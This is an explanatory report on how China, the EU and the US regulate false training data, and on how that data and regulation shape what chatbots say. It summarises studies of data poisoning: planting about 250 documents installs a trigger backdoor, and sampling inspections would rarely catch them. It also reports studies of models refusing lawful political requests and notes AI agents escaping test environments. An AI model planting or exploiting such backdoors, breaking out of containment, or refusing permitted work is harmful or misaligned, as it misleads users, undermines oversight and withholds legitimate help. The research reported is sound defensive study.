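When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) put 59 percent on the correct solution. Smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed a consistent false rule, even the larger model put only 49 percent on the correct one. A preference for the correct solution did appear with one other false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, so consistency isn't the whole explanation.

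The models were tiny and the subject was mathematics, but the distinction probably matters for web text as well. *Believe It or Not*, which implanted false claims through synthetic documents, found that the claims took hold best when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly, and that the documents' realism mattered much less. A rule that counts false statements would treat a hundred pages with different wrong dates for a battle the same as a hundred pages that repeat one wrong date, even though the different dates may partly cancel out in training and the repeated one would be harder to overcome.

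### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

False pages would do less harm if a model learned to discount the sources they come from. A model could plausibly learn this because true statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones. A model that tracks whether a document has been accurate so far can therefore predict the rest of it better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that this is why models develop an internal signal for truth. In its tests on Meta's Llama 3 8B, placing false sentences before a statement changed how the model completed it, as the theory predicts.

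Models also learn something about publishers' reputations. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text have learned to treat some news outlets as more credible than others. Their preferences correlated with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose judgments are contested, though they differed from the ratings in some cases. The study covered eight outlets, mostly in English.

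It is less clear that these associations protect a model during training. *Believe It or Not* cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) suggesting that models learn more from documents that look reliable. In its own experiments, however, changing which people and institutions made a false claim had little effect on whether the model accepted it. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance somewhat. If these results hold generally, technical language may influence a model more than the source of a claim does.

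A model can also learn to judge claims by how plausible they sound instead of whether they are true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models a series of obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges by plausibility will do badly on this test. Performance rose and fell during pretraining, so more training on the same mixture did not reliably teach models to tell true claims from plausible ones.

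Telling a model that a source is unreliable doesn't always stop the source from influencing its answers. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a hint from a predictor whose accuracy was stated. Both models moved substantially towards the hinted answer even when the stated accuracy was 25 percent, which makes the hint uninformative, or 0 percent, which means the hinted answer is wrong. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two sources while ignoring the untrustworthy one. No model fully succeeded, and in one comparison the untrustworthy source influenced 24 percent of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43 percent by Llama 3.3. The models in the second study are old, and both studies tested text in the prompt rather than training data, but the results give little reason to expect that models handle unreliable training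 text well on their own.

If models learn about truth by contrasting reliable and unreliable documents, removing every falsehood from the training data might weaken their ability to recognise false claims. In a corpus without false statements, all documents would be equally reliable, so tracking their accuracy would not help a model during training. A chatbot trained on it would still encounter false claims from users and in search results.

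This worry is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it directly by training one model on a cleaned corpus and another on the original, then comparing how well they spot false claims. Related work suggests that a developer could teach the contrast between true and false claims later. *Beyond Belief* (2026) describes a defence in which models train on 249 examples of misinformation, each paired with a reply that declines to act on it. People can check a set that small, and training on it is much more controlled than leaving unmarked falsehoods in the corpus.

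### Planted documents and percentage limits

Percentage limits like China's rest on the idea that a small share of bad text does little harm. For a model's overall quality, this is broadly right. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text in which they had corrupted a chosen share, ε, and compared them with models trained on clean text. They measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary clean text, and found that the loss roughly followed

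loss = C × ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A smaller share of corrupted text therefore means a smaller loss. The corruption in these experiments was random, so the formula describes damage to general ability and not belief in any particular falsehood.

Deliberately planted documents have a different effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training text to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the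 training text.

A percentage limit cannot exclude so few documents. In a corpus of a billion documents, China's 4 percent tolerance allows 40 million bad ones, which is 160,000 times as many as the 250. Inspectors who sampled 4,000 documents would find one of the 250 only about once in a thousand tries, and they would have to read about 12 million to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. A percentage limit also allows more bad documents as the corpus grows, so it is most lenient towards the largest models.

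The experiment tested a narrow behaviour that appears only after a trigger, and the number may not apply to false beliefs. Nothing else in the corpus mentioned the trigger phrase, but someone who wanted to change a model's answer about the capital of France would have to outweigh millions of pages that name Paris. Far fewer pages would mention a little-known councillor, so a few hundred might be enough to plant a false accusation. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour, so the effects of some planted text may fade.

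Adding clean data is not a reliable remedy either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting bad examples with clean ones during post-training can strengthen the bad examples' effect. In its experiments, models trained on 500 bad examples and 100,000 clean ones, mostly number sequences, learned to answer certain prompts in German. Including ordinary instructions and answers in the clean data weakened this behaviour, and using only ordinary instructions as the clean data prevented it. A developer could therefore lower the percentage of bad examples in a data set, comply more easily with a limit, and end up with a worse model.

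## How are the rules enforced?

China is the only major jurisdiction where a regulator routinely reviews how a developer handled its training data before the public can use a service. Chinese authorities have acted against thousands of AI products since 2025. Yet no published penalty in China, the European Union or the United States is known to have been based on false statements in training data.

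### One Chinese service, from application to release

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot built on its own model must file the service with the CAC, the national internet regulator, if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Officials seem to read that phrase broadly. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), reported that most generative models in China need the CAC's approval before release.

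A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model has an easier route. It registers with its local cyberspace office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's November 2026 notice. Services that synthesise text, speech or images and can sway public opinion must also file their algorithms, according to Han Kun's April 2026 overview.

The Hangzhou company begins with a safety assessment, which its own staff or an outside firm can carry out. Under TC260-003, the 2024 document on which the current standard is based, the assessor had to reach a separate conclusion on each requirement, and at least three responsible people had to sign a self-assessment.

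The appendix to the current standard, GB/T 45654, which CSET translated, describes each check, most of which start with paperwork. For pages the company crawled itself, the assessor picks at least 1,000 items and looks for a record of when and where the company collected each one. The assessor then picks another 100 to see whether any came from a site that didn't allow copying. For data the company bought, the assessor reads a tenth of the purchase records, which must include the seller's commitments on "source, quality, and safety" and proof that the company reviewed them.

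Those commitments on quality are the part of the source checks that comes closest to addressing accuracy, and the assessor only has to confirm that they exist. The assessor also reads annotation logs to check that different people wrote and reviewed the labels and that annotators redid faulty batches. The data samples described earlier are mainly used to search for banned content. A company could therefore have all its records in order even if its corpus contained 50,000 pages claiming that a herbal tea prevents measles.

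Next the company applies to the cyberspace office of its province, Zhejiang. The application usually includes a form, the assessment report, the user agreement, the annotation rules, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions, but not the corpus. Provincial officials try out the service and may ask for changes before they pass the application to the national CAC, which tests the service again and decides.

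The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether the model gave safe answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that it would decline to answer. About half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These figures are at least ten times the minimums in the written standard, so a company that prepared only the minimum might have struggled with the tests.

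A reader's comment at Language Log reproduces several questions from a Fudan University test set, which the *Financial Times* had published. One asks how to criticise "a certain large Asian country" for economic policies that hinder the market. Another requests five attention-grabbing Twitter topics about cooperation between the United States and Taiwan. Neither has a correct answer in the way a question about measles does, and a model could satisfy the regulator on both and still be wrong about vaccines.

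Applicants do not always learn why they failed. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the firm failed its first attempt for unclear reasons and had to ask other companies for advice. It passed the second time, but the process took months.

This uncertainty has created a market for help. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that specialised agencies prepare companies for the tests. Lawyers offer related services. Chen Chengzheng, a lawyer in Fujian, says in a slide presentation that he has worked on more than 20 projects on AI compliance and filings for algorithms, models and apps.

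GB/T 45654 suggests that providers optimise a model with a bank of risky questions and then test it again. If a provider uses the same questions both times, the second test partly measures how well the model has learned those questions, so the score may rise even if the model has not otherwise improved.

### After release

Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company must display the model's name and filing number in its app. It must also employ people to monitor the service, and it must suspend users who keep entering banned content. In 2024 the limit was three improper questions in a row or five in a day, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

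The company must also repeat its own safety assessment after every "important" update to the model, and inspectors look for the record of the new assessment. The requirement does not define "important", so a developer that replaced a tenth of its corpus could plausibly call the change routine.

Inspectors can go further under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which requires a provider to explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and its algorithms when the authorities ask, and to give them technical and data support. Officials could therefore demand a sample of the corpus and check the claims in it, but there is no public account of them doing so.

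The number of services to supervise is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 services with completed national filings at the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. The CAC accepted 497 more in the next ten months, bringing the total to 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps and functions had registered locally.

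In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted 133 services, or roughly three per working day. Its notice doesn't give the number of applications that failed or that companies withdrew. Without those figures, nobody outside the regulator can calculate a pass rate or see how often problems with data delayed an application.

### What the campaigns did about training data

Besides the filing system, the CAC runs enforcement campaigns lasting several months. The 2025 campaign included the most direct threat so far against false training data. Its opening notice, translated in China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse of AI”* (2025), listed "lax management of training corpus" among six problems the first phase would target. Examples included training on "false, invalid, and untrue content" from the web, relying on illegal data sources, and failing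 to check and clean the corpus regularly.

The notice set no threshold for false content. Read literally, it applied to every developer that trains on web text, because their data always includes some false content. An official could treat the notice as requiring regular data cleaning, which developers can do, or as grounds to penalise almost any developer.

By June 2025 Chinese authorities had dealt with over 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 items of content and shut down over 3,700 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The abuses it mentions are face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels on AI-generated content, and it gives no figure for training data.

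The individual cases from that campaign are similar. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reports that Shanghai's regulator penalised three applications for operating without completing the required procedure. Zhejiang's regulator ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not had a safety assessment. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes other Shanghai cases in which platforms skipped their assessments and then generated pornography, violent material and content that violated people's data rights. Some had to suspend their services during an official review. Beijing's regulator asked companies to strengthen their evaluation of training data, among other things, but IAPP reports no penalty for failing to do so.

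The CAC launched its next campaign on 30 April 2026. The agency planned to check large models' registration, safety review and "the security of model training datasets", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) also lists data poisoning. Neither account repeats the 2025 wording about false and untrue content, which suggests officials had become more concerned about security than about ordinary errors.

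Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that in the campaign's first phase the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, cleared over 6 million items of content and took down nine open-source data sets. Removing those data sets is the closest that any published Chinese action has come to a sanction against training data. Xinhua calls them non-compliant but doesn't name them or say what was wrong with them, so the problem might have been falsehoods, or it might have been pornography, personal data or banned political material.

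Zhejiang's office also ordered corrections relating to training-data safety and poisoning, among other matters. Its examples are better "semantic judgement" and frequent regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each system change. These sound like repairs to content filters. According to the same report, DeepSeek added software to its data collection that looks for anomalies, to stop hidden manipulation by malicious samples. This addresses the kind of attack Souly and colleagues studied, which percentage limits miss.

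Most other published totals concern what people post. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that regulators penalised 13,421 accounts in February 2026 in a drive against unlabelled AI content, some of which included invented stories and impersonations. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives later figures of over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These campaigns did target false content, but only after people had published it.

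### Penalties, and the limits of Chinese enforcement

A provider that breaches the Interim Measures faces penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, Article 21 lets officials issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The April 2023 draft also allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the drafters removed them. No other Chinese law sets a general penalty for inaccurate text in training data, so a breach of the truth clause in Article 7(4) would probably lead to a warning or a correction order first.

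Companies may fear commercial damage more than legal penalties. In 2023, an article generated by a chatbot from iFlytek, a large Chinese AI company, insulted Mao Zedong. The company then lost $1.6 billion in market value, according to China Media Project. The complaint was that the article disparaged "the great man", regardless of whether it was accurate. A developer that learns from this case will spend more on political filters than on fact-checking.

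CSET doubts whether officials can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. The rule on personal information, which CSET describes just before raising this doubt, is a good example. The assessor draws 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If only one item in 1,000 contained personal information without a legal basis, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 2 percent.

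Web pages name people so often that a developer could pass only if officials accepted a generous legal basis, such as the rule that allows reasonable use of information already public. The truth requirements are weak for a different reason. A company can satisfy them with a plan and some logs, and a fast release schedule does little to prevent that.

Some officials may also prefer not to enforce the rules too strictly. The *Wall Street Journal*'s December 2025 report, summarised in Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), described a fear that heavy regulation would leave China with "second-tier status" behind the United States.

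### The European Union: broad powers, little use on accuracy

No authority has enforced Article 10 of the AI Act, because it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. National market surveillance authorities will then enforce it. Article 74 entitles them to full access to a high-risk system's training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate, as far as their task requires. A provider that breaches Article 10 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's 2021 proposal had put such breaches in the top tier of fines, at up to €30 million or 6 percent.

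The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, require changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the provider. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

None of this lets the Commission punish a developer for falsehoods in its training data, because the rules for general-purpose models don't require accuracy. It could act against a provider that published no summary of its training content, or a misleading one. The rules do cover copyright, but even there a recital of the Act says the Commission's AI Office should not check the training data work by work.

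The Commission's first inquiries under these powers concern security. Euronews reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month. The most likely legal ground is Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models secure. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

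Data-protection regulators have come closer to enforcing accuracy. On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. One of the Garante's reasons was that ChatGPT's information about people did not always match the facts, contrary to Article 5 of the GDPR. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training, did not inform the people concerned and did not check users' ages. The accuracy objection concerned ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI restored the service without having to clean its training data.

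In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for failing to notify it of a data breach, training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, poor transparency and missing age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The fine would not have set a precedent on accuracy even if the court had upheld it.

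Noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, has filed two complaints based directly on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him it could block answers about him but could not correct the date. Noyb argued that OpenAI's response also breached his right to see the data held about him. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025.

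That month noyb filed a second complaint, this one in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons. The same answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. A newer version of ChatGPT searched the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model.

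No web page is known to have accused Holmen of murder. An inspector who checked every page about him in the training corpus might have found nothing wrong, so the case is a much stronger argument for a rule about outputs than for one about training data. No regulator is publicly known to have upheld either complaint.

The Irish regulator is examining whether the social network X lawfully and openly used Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and it could find a breach even if every post was true. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2025) lists the inquiry among the enforcement news of April 2025.

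Courts can act faster when an AI gives a false answer. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued an injunction against xAI, Grok's developer, after Grok claimed that taxpayers funded Campact, a German campaign group that is in fact funded by donations. Campact relied on its right to protect its reputation, so it didn't have to prove where Grok had got the claim.

### The United States: no known contract case

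No US agency is publicly known to have rejected a model, demanded a correction or ended a contract under the truth-seeking or neutrality principles. The rules are new, and the GSA clause took effect only in October. If an official reported a slanted answer and the vendor quietly changed its instructions to the model, the public might never learn of the correction.

Grok has been the closest thing to a test case. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", two weeks before the president signed the order on unbiased AI. *Wired* reported that GSA then dropped xAI from a planned offer to federal agencies. In August a coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from government, arguing that it failed both of the order's principles. GSA instead signed an agreement in September that let agencies buy Grok for 42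 cents each.

This is weak evidence about how officials read the principles, because the budget office had not yet issued its guidance. But it shows the difficulty with a standard that has no pass mark. Public Citizen could point to appalling answers and GSA to a repaired model, with no agreed test to decide between them.

In the government's most prominent break with an AI company, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after the company sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump called Anthropic "woke", but the legal basis for the designation was procurement-security law, not the truth-seeking and neutrality principles. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

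Consumer law has produced a case that involves training data. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The Commission alleged that the company had trained the tool to work effectively only on academic writing, though it claimed broader training, and that the tool was right 53 percent of the time on general text. The violation was deceiving customers, so Workado could lawfully have sold the same tool trained on the same data if it had described both honestly.

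### Records, samples or answers

Inspectors can examine a developer's records, a sample of its data or the finished model's answers. The table shows what each regime allows.

| Regime | Records | Training data | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, filing and inspection | Source tests, contracts, annotation logs, technical plans | Samples during the assessment; officials can ask for more | Question banks before release; monitoring and public reports afterwards |
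| EU, Article 10 (from December 2027) | Technical documentation | Full access where the task requires it | Tests of the system |
| EU, general-purpose models | Documentation and a public summary of training content | No routine sampling | Evaluation by the Commission |
| EU, GDPR | Records of processing and replies to complaints | Access to personal data on demand | Usually the start of a complaint |
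| US, federal contracts | Model or data cards and user policies; more on request | No right to a sample in the guidance | Staff reports and government tests |

Records are the easiest to inspect, and they suit duties such as redoing a faulty batch of labels. They are also what a company can most easily produce without improving its data. The Hangzhou company might log monthly assessments of its data without removing the pages about herbal tea and measles. An inspector would need to check a sample of the pages to discover that.

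A sample of the data gives better evidence of its general quality, but someone has to decide what counts as an error. China's assessors avoid most of that work by checking the data against a list of banned content.

Anyone can see and collect a chatbot's answers. An official can ask whether herbal tea prevents measles and, if the chatbot says yes, identify a possible violation within a minute. But a false answer does not show whether the training data caused it.

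It is easier to punish a company for a model's answer than for false training data, which probably explains much of the lack of case law on such data. A regulator pursuing a company over its training data would have to find the false pages, show that they broke a defined standard and, if it wanted to link them to a harm, trace their effect on the model. For an answer, it needs little more evidence than a screenshot. Article 9 of China's Interim Measures already makes providers responsible for their outputs, so Chinese officials have little reason to attempt a case over training data.

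Checking the accuracy of training data is easier when the data set is small. From December 2027, a European inspector could draw 500 applications from a hiring tool's training data, compare each forklift licence entry with the original document, and give the provider a list of wrong entries to correct. No regulator has publicly attempted this with a web-scale corpus.

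## Do the rules shape what models say and value?

Rules can change models even when no one is penalized, because a company that needs approval will adjust its chatbot before it applies. It is harder to prove that a rule had this effect, because a model may give the answer a government wants for reasons unrelated to AI law.

### Four causes of the same answer

A Chinese chatbot asked what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989 might leave out the army's killing of protesters for several reasons. The model may have learned from Chinese web pages that seldom mention the killings, because censors delete pages that do. The developer may have filtered the few remaining pages out of the training data. During post-training, annotators may have taught the model to avoid the subject. Or the model may have written a full answer that a separate filter on the service then replaced.

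An AI law can require the filtering, the post-training and the service filter, but a developer might also choose them for its own reasons. Control of the press alone can cause the gap in the web pages. These causes can act together, but each should leave different evidence. In the table, "weights" are the internal numbers that training produces, and a "base model" is a model without post-training.

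| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Media the model learned from | Foreign developers' models show the same slant, most strongly in that country's language |
| Filtering of the data | The base model lacks the fact, and a model trained on the unfiltered text has it |
| Post-training | The base model gives the fact and the finished model withholds it |
| Filter on the service | The same weights answer freely when someone runs them on another computer |

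If a base model states a fact and the finished model refuses to, post-training caused the refusal, but this evidence doesn't show why the developer trained the model that way. The developer may have been obeying the law or just avoiding a scandal like iFlytek's.

### How state media reach foreign models

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies that provide the best evidence on the media a model learns from. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long stretches of the same wording.

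About 3.1 million of the corpus's 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched. That is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a check of publishers would miss the other 88 percent. This helps explain why Li and colleagues, who identified state media by web address, put its share of Chinese pages at 0.2 percent. The matching text, which is not necessarily false, would also tend to pass China's own data tests, which mainly screen for banned content.

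Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the team looked for traces of it in the models' output. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text and gave the first ten words of each to five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Their training data therefore very probably included this text, although completing a phrase doesn't show that the text affects other answers.

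To test for such an effect, Waight and colleagues gave extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, a Meta model originally trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics, and a third on other Chinese web pages. All of them then had the same post-training in English. GPT-4o judged whether their answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than those of a model without the extra pretraining. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the first version gave more favourable answers almost 80 percent of the time.

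All three kinds of text had some effect in that direction, but scripted news had the strongest. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China "a democratic country". The effect also spread to Japanese and, less strongly, Korean.

This experiment provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect among the six studies because it changes the training data directly. But the model's exposure to state text was unrealistic. In the scripted version, every added document was state text, compared with 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The model was also trained on these documents last, when new text tends to have the most influence. The researchers describe the result as a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that they don't know how closely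 the experiment resembles commercial training.

If the mechanism works in commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In November 2023 the team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the language of each question. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing would produce.

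A language model judged the Chinese answer more favourable 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its national language's speakers. The team asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries, the two were similar or the national-language answers were slightly more critical.

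That correlation has other possible explanations. People who fear prosecution may praise their government online without being given a script, and people who see only state news may sincerely approve of the government. Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is decisive, and that they could not compare a commercial model with an identical one that had never been trained on state-controlled media. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together. They seem right about the direction of the influence, but its size in commercial models is unknown.

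The original audits used models that are now old, so Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies on newer ones for their companion site. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases than the older ones had. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

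A government can influence foreign models through the text its newspapers publish, even if it has no AI laws. China controlled its press long before it regulated chatbots, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not file their models with the Chinese regulator. The researchers think the influence so far has probably been unintentional.

### American models that decline to criticise

Models can also favour a government by refusing to help its critics. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten American and Chinese models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, it asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including the United States and Japan,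 have no such laws or do not enforce them.

On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of requests about the others. The Board asked in English from an Australian internet address and turned off the cloud providers' optional filters, so neither the user's location nor those filters can explain the gap. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 16 percent about the others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent about the restrictive places and none about the others. DeepSeek's R1 also refused 30 percent about the restrictive places, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about either group.

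These refusals don't seem to reflect approval of the governments. When the models gave yes-or-no opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer places. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the more restrictive places, often citing the danger or the law. A model trained to protect users from harm could behave this way without any exposure to propaganda.

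The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. Some refusals from Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. Several models gave responses citing a general rule against criticising political leaders, then wrote flyers attacking Donald Trump. The variation between developers suggests that much depends on their own choices. Because of that variation, a refusal to criticise Xi Jinping is not, on its own, evidence that Chinese regulation influenced the model.

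### Chinese models on Chinese politics

Models made in China nevertheless differ from others on Chinese politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. The questions covered human-rights reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. Pan and Xu usually asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

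When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also generally gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

False statements were less consistently tied to a model's origin. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. They put about 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers in that category, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models they scored. But the figure for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8 percent, within the American range.

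Some of the inaccurate answers rejected the question's premise. One claimed that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. An answer about internet censorship said only that the internet was managed "in accordance with the law" and left out the system that blocks foreign sites. One model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That answer may be an ordinary hallucination caused by a lack of text about him, although censorship could also explain that lack.

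Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of Chinese training text. If the text were the main cause, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology or general caution can't explain the whole gap either.

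The timing is also consistent with an effect of regulation. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and the Chinese models released later refused more. However, ChatGLM is only one early model, and its academic origins may have made its developers less cautious. The study was observational and does not claim to show that regulation caused the refusals.

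Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a tighter design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The same request could therefore concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Four newer Chinese models and four American ones gave these refusal rates in English:

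| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. The request was otherwise identical, so a general reluctance to discuss politics cannot explain the difference. The American models showed a smaller difference, which fits the Oversight Board's results.

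The refusals also matched a pattern found in earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could lead to collective action. In the new experiment, the Chinese models refused 41.7 percent of requests to express criticism of a government and 65.7 percent of requests to organise people against it. They also refused 23.6 percent of requests to express support for the government and 53.7 percent of requests to organise people in support of it. If these models have something like political values, wariness of collective action describes them better than loyalty to the government.

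When asked in Chinese, the models redirected the user or gave heavily qualified help, without openly refusing, in 23 percent of their political answers, compared with 2 percent in English. A test that counted only refusals would make the models look more open in Chinese than they are. Liu and colleagues could not determine whether the behaviour came from training data, post-training or efforts to comply with the rules. They also counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals, so their figures reflect the provider's filtering as well as the models' behaviour.

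### Official narratives in place of refusals

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how often three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025).

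The absolute rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. CAISI ran the weights on its own computers, so no filter on DeepSeek's service could have affected these results.

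NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) reports that answers from Moonshot's model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set by then, so these scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones for V3.1.

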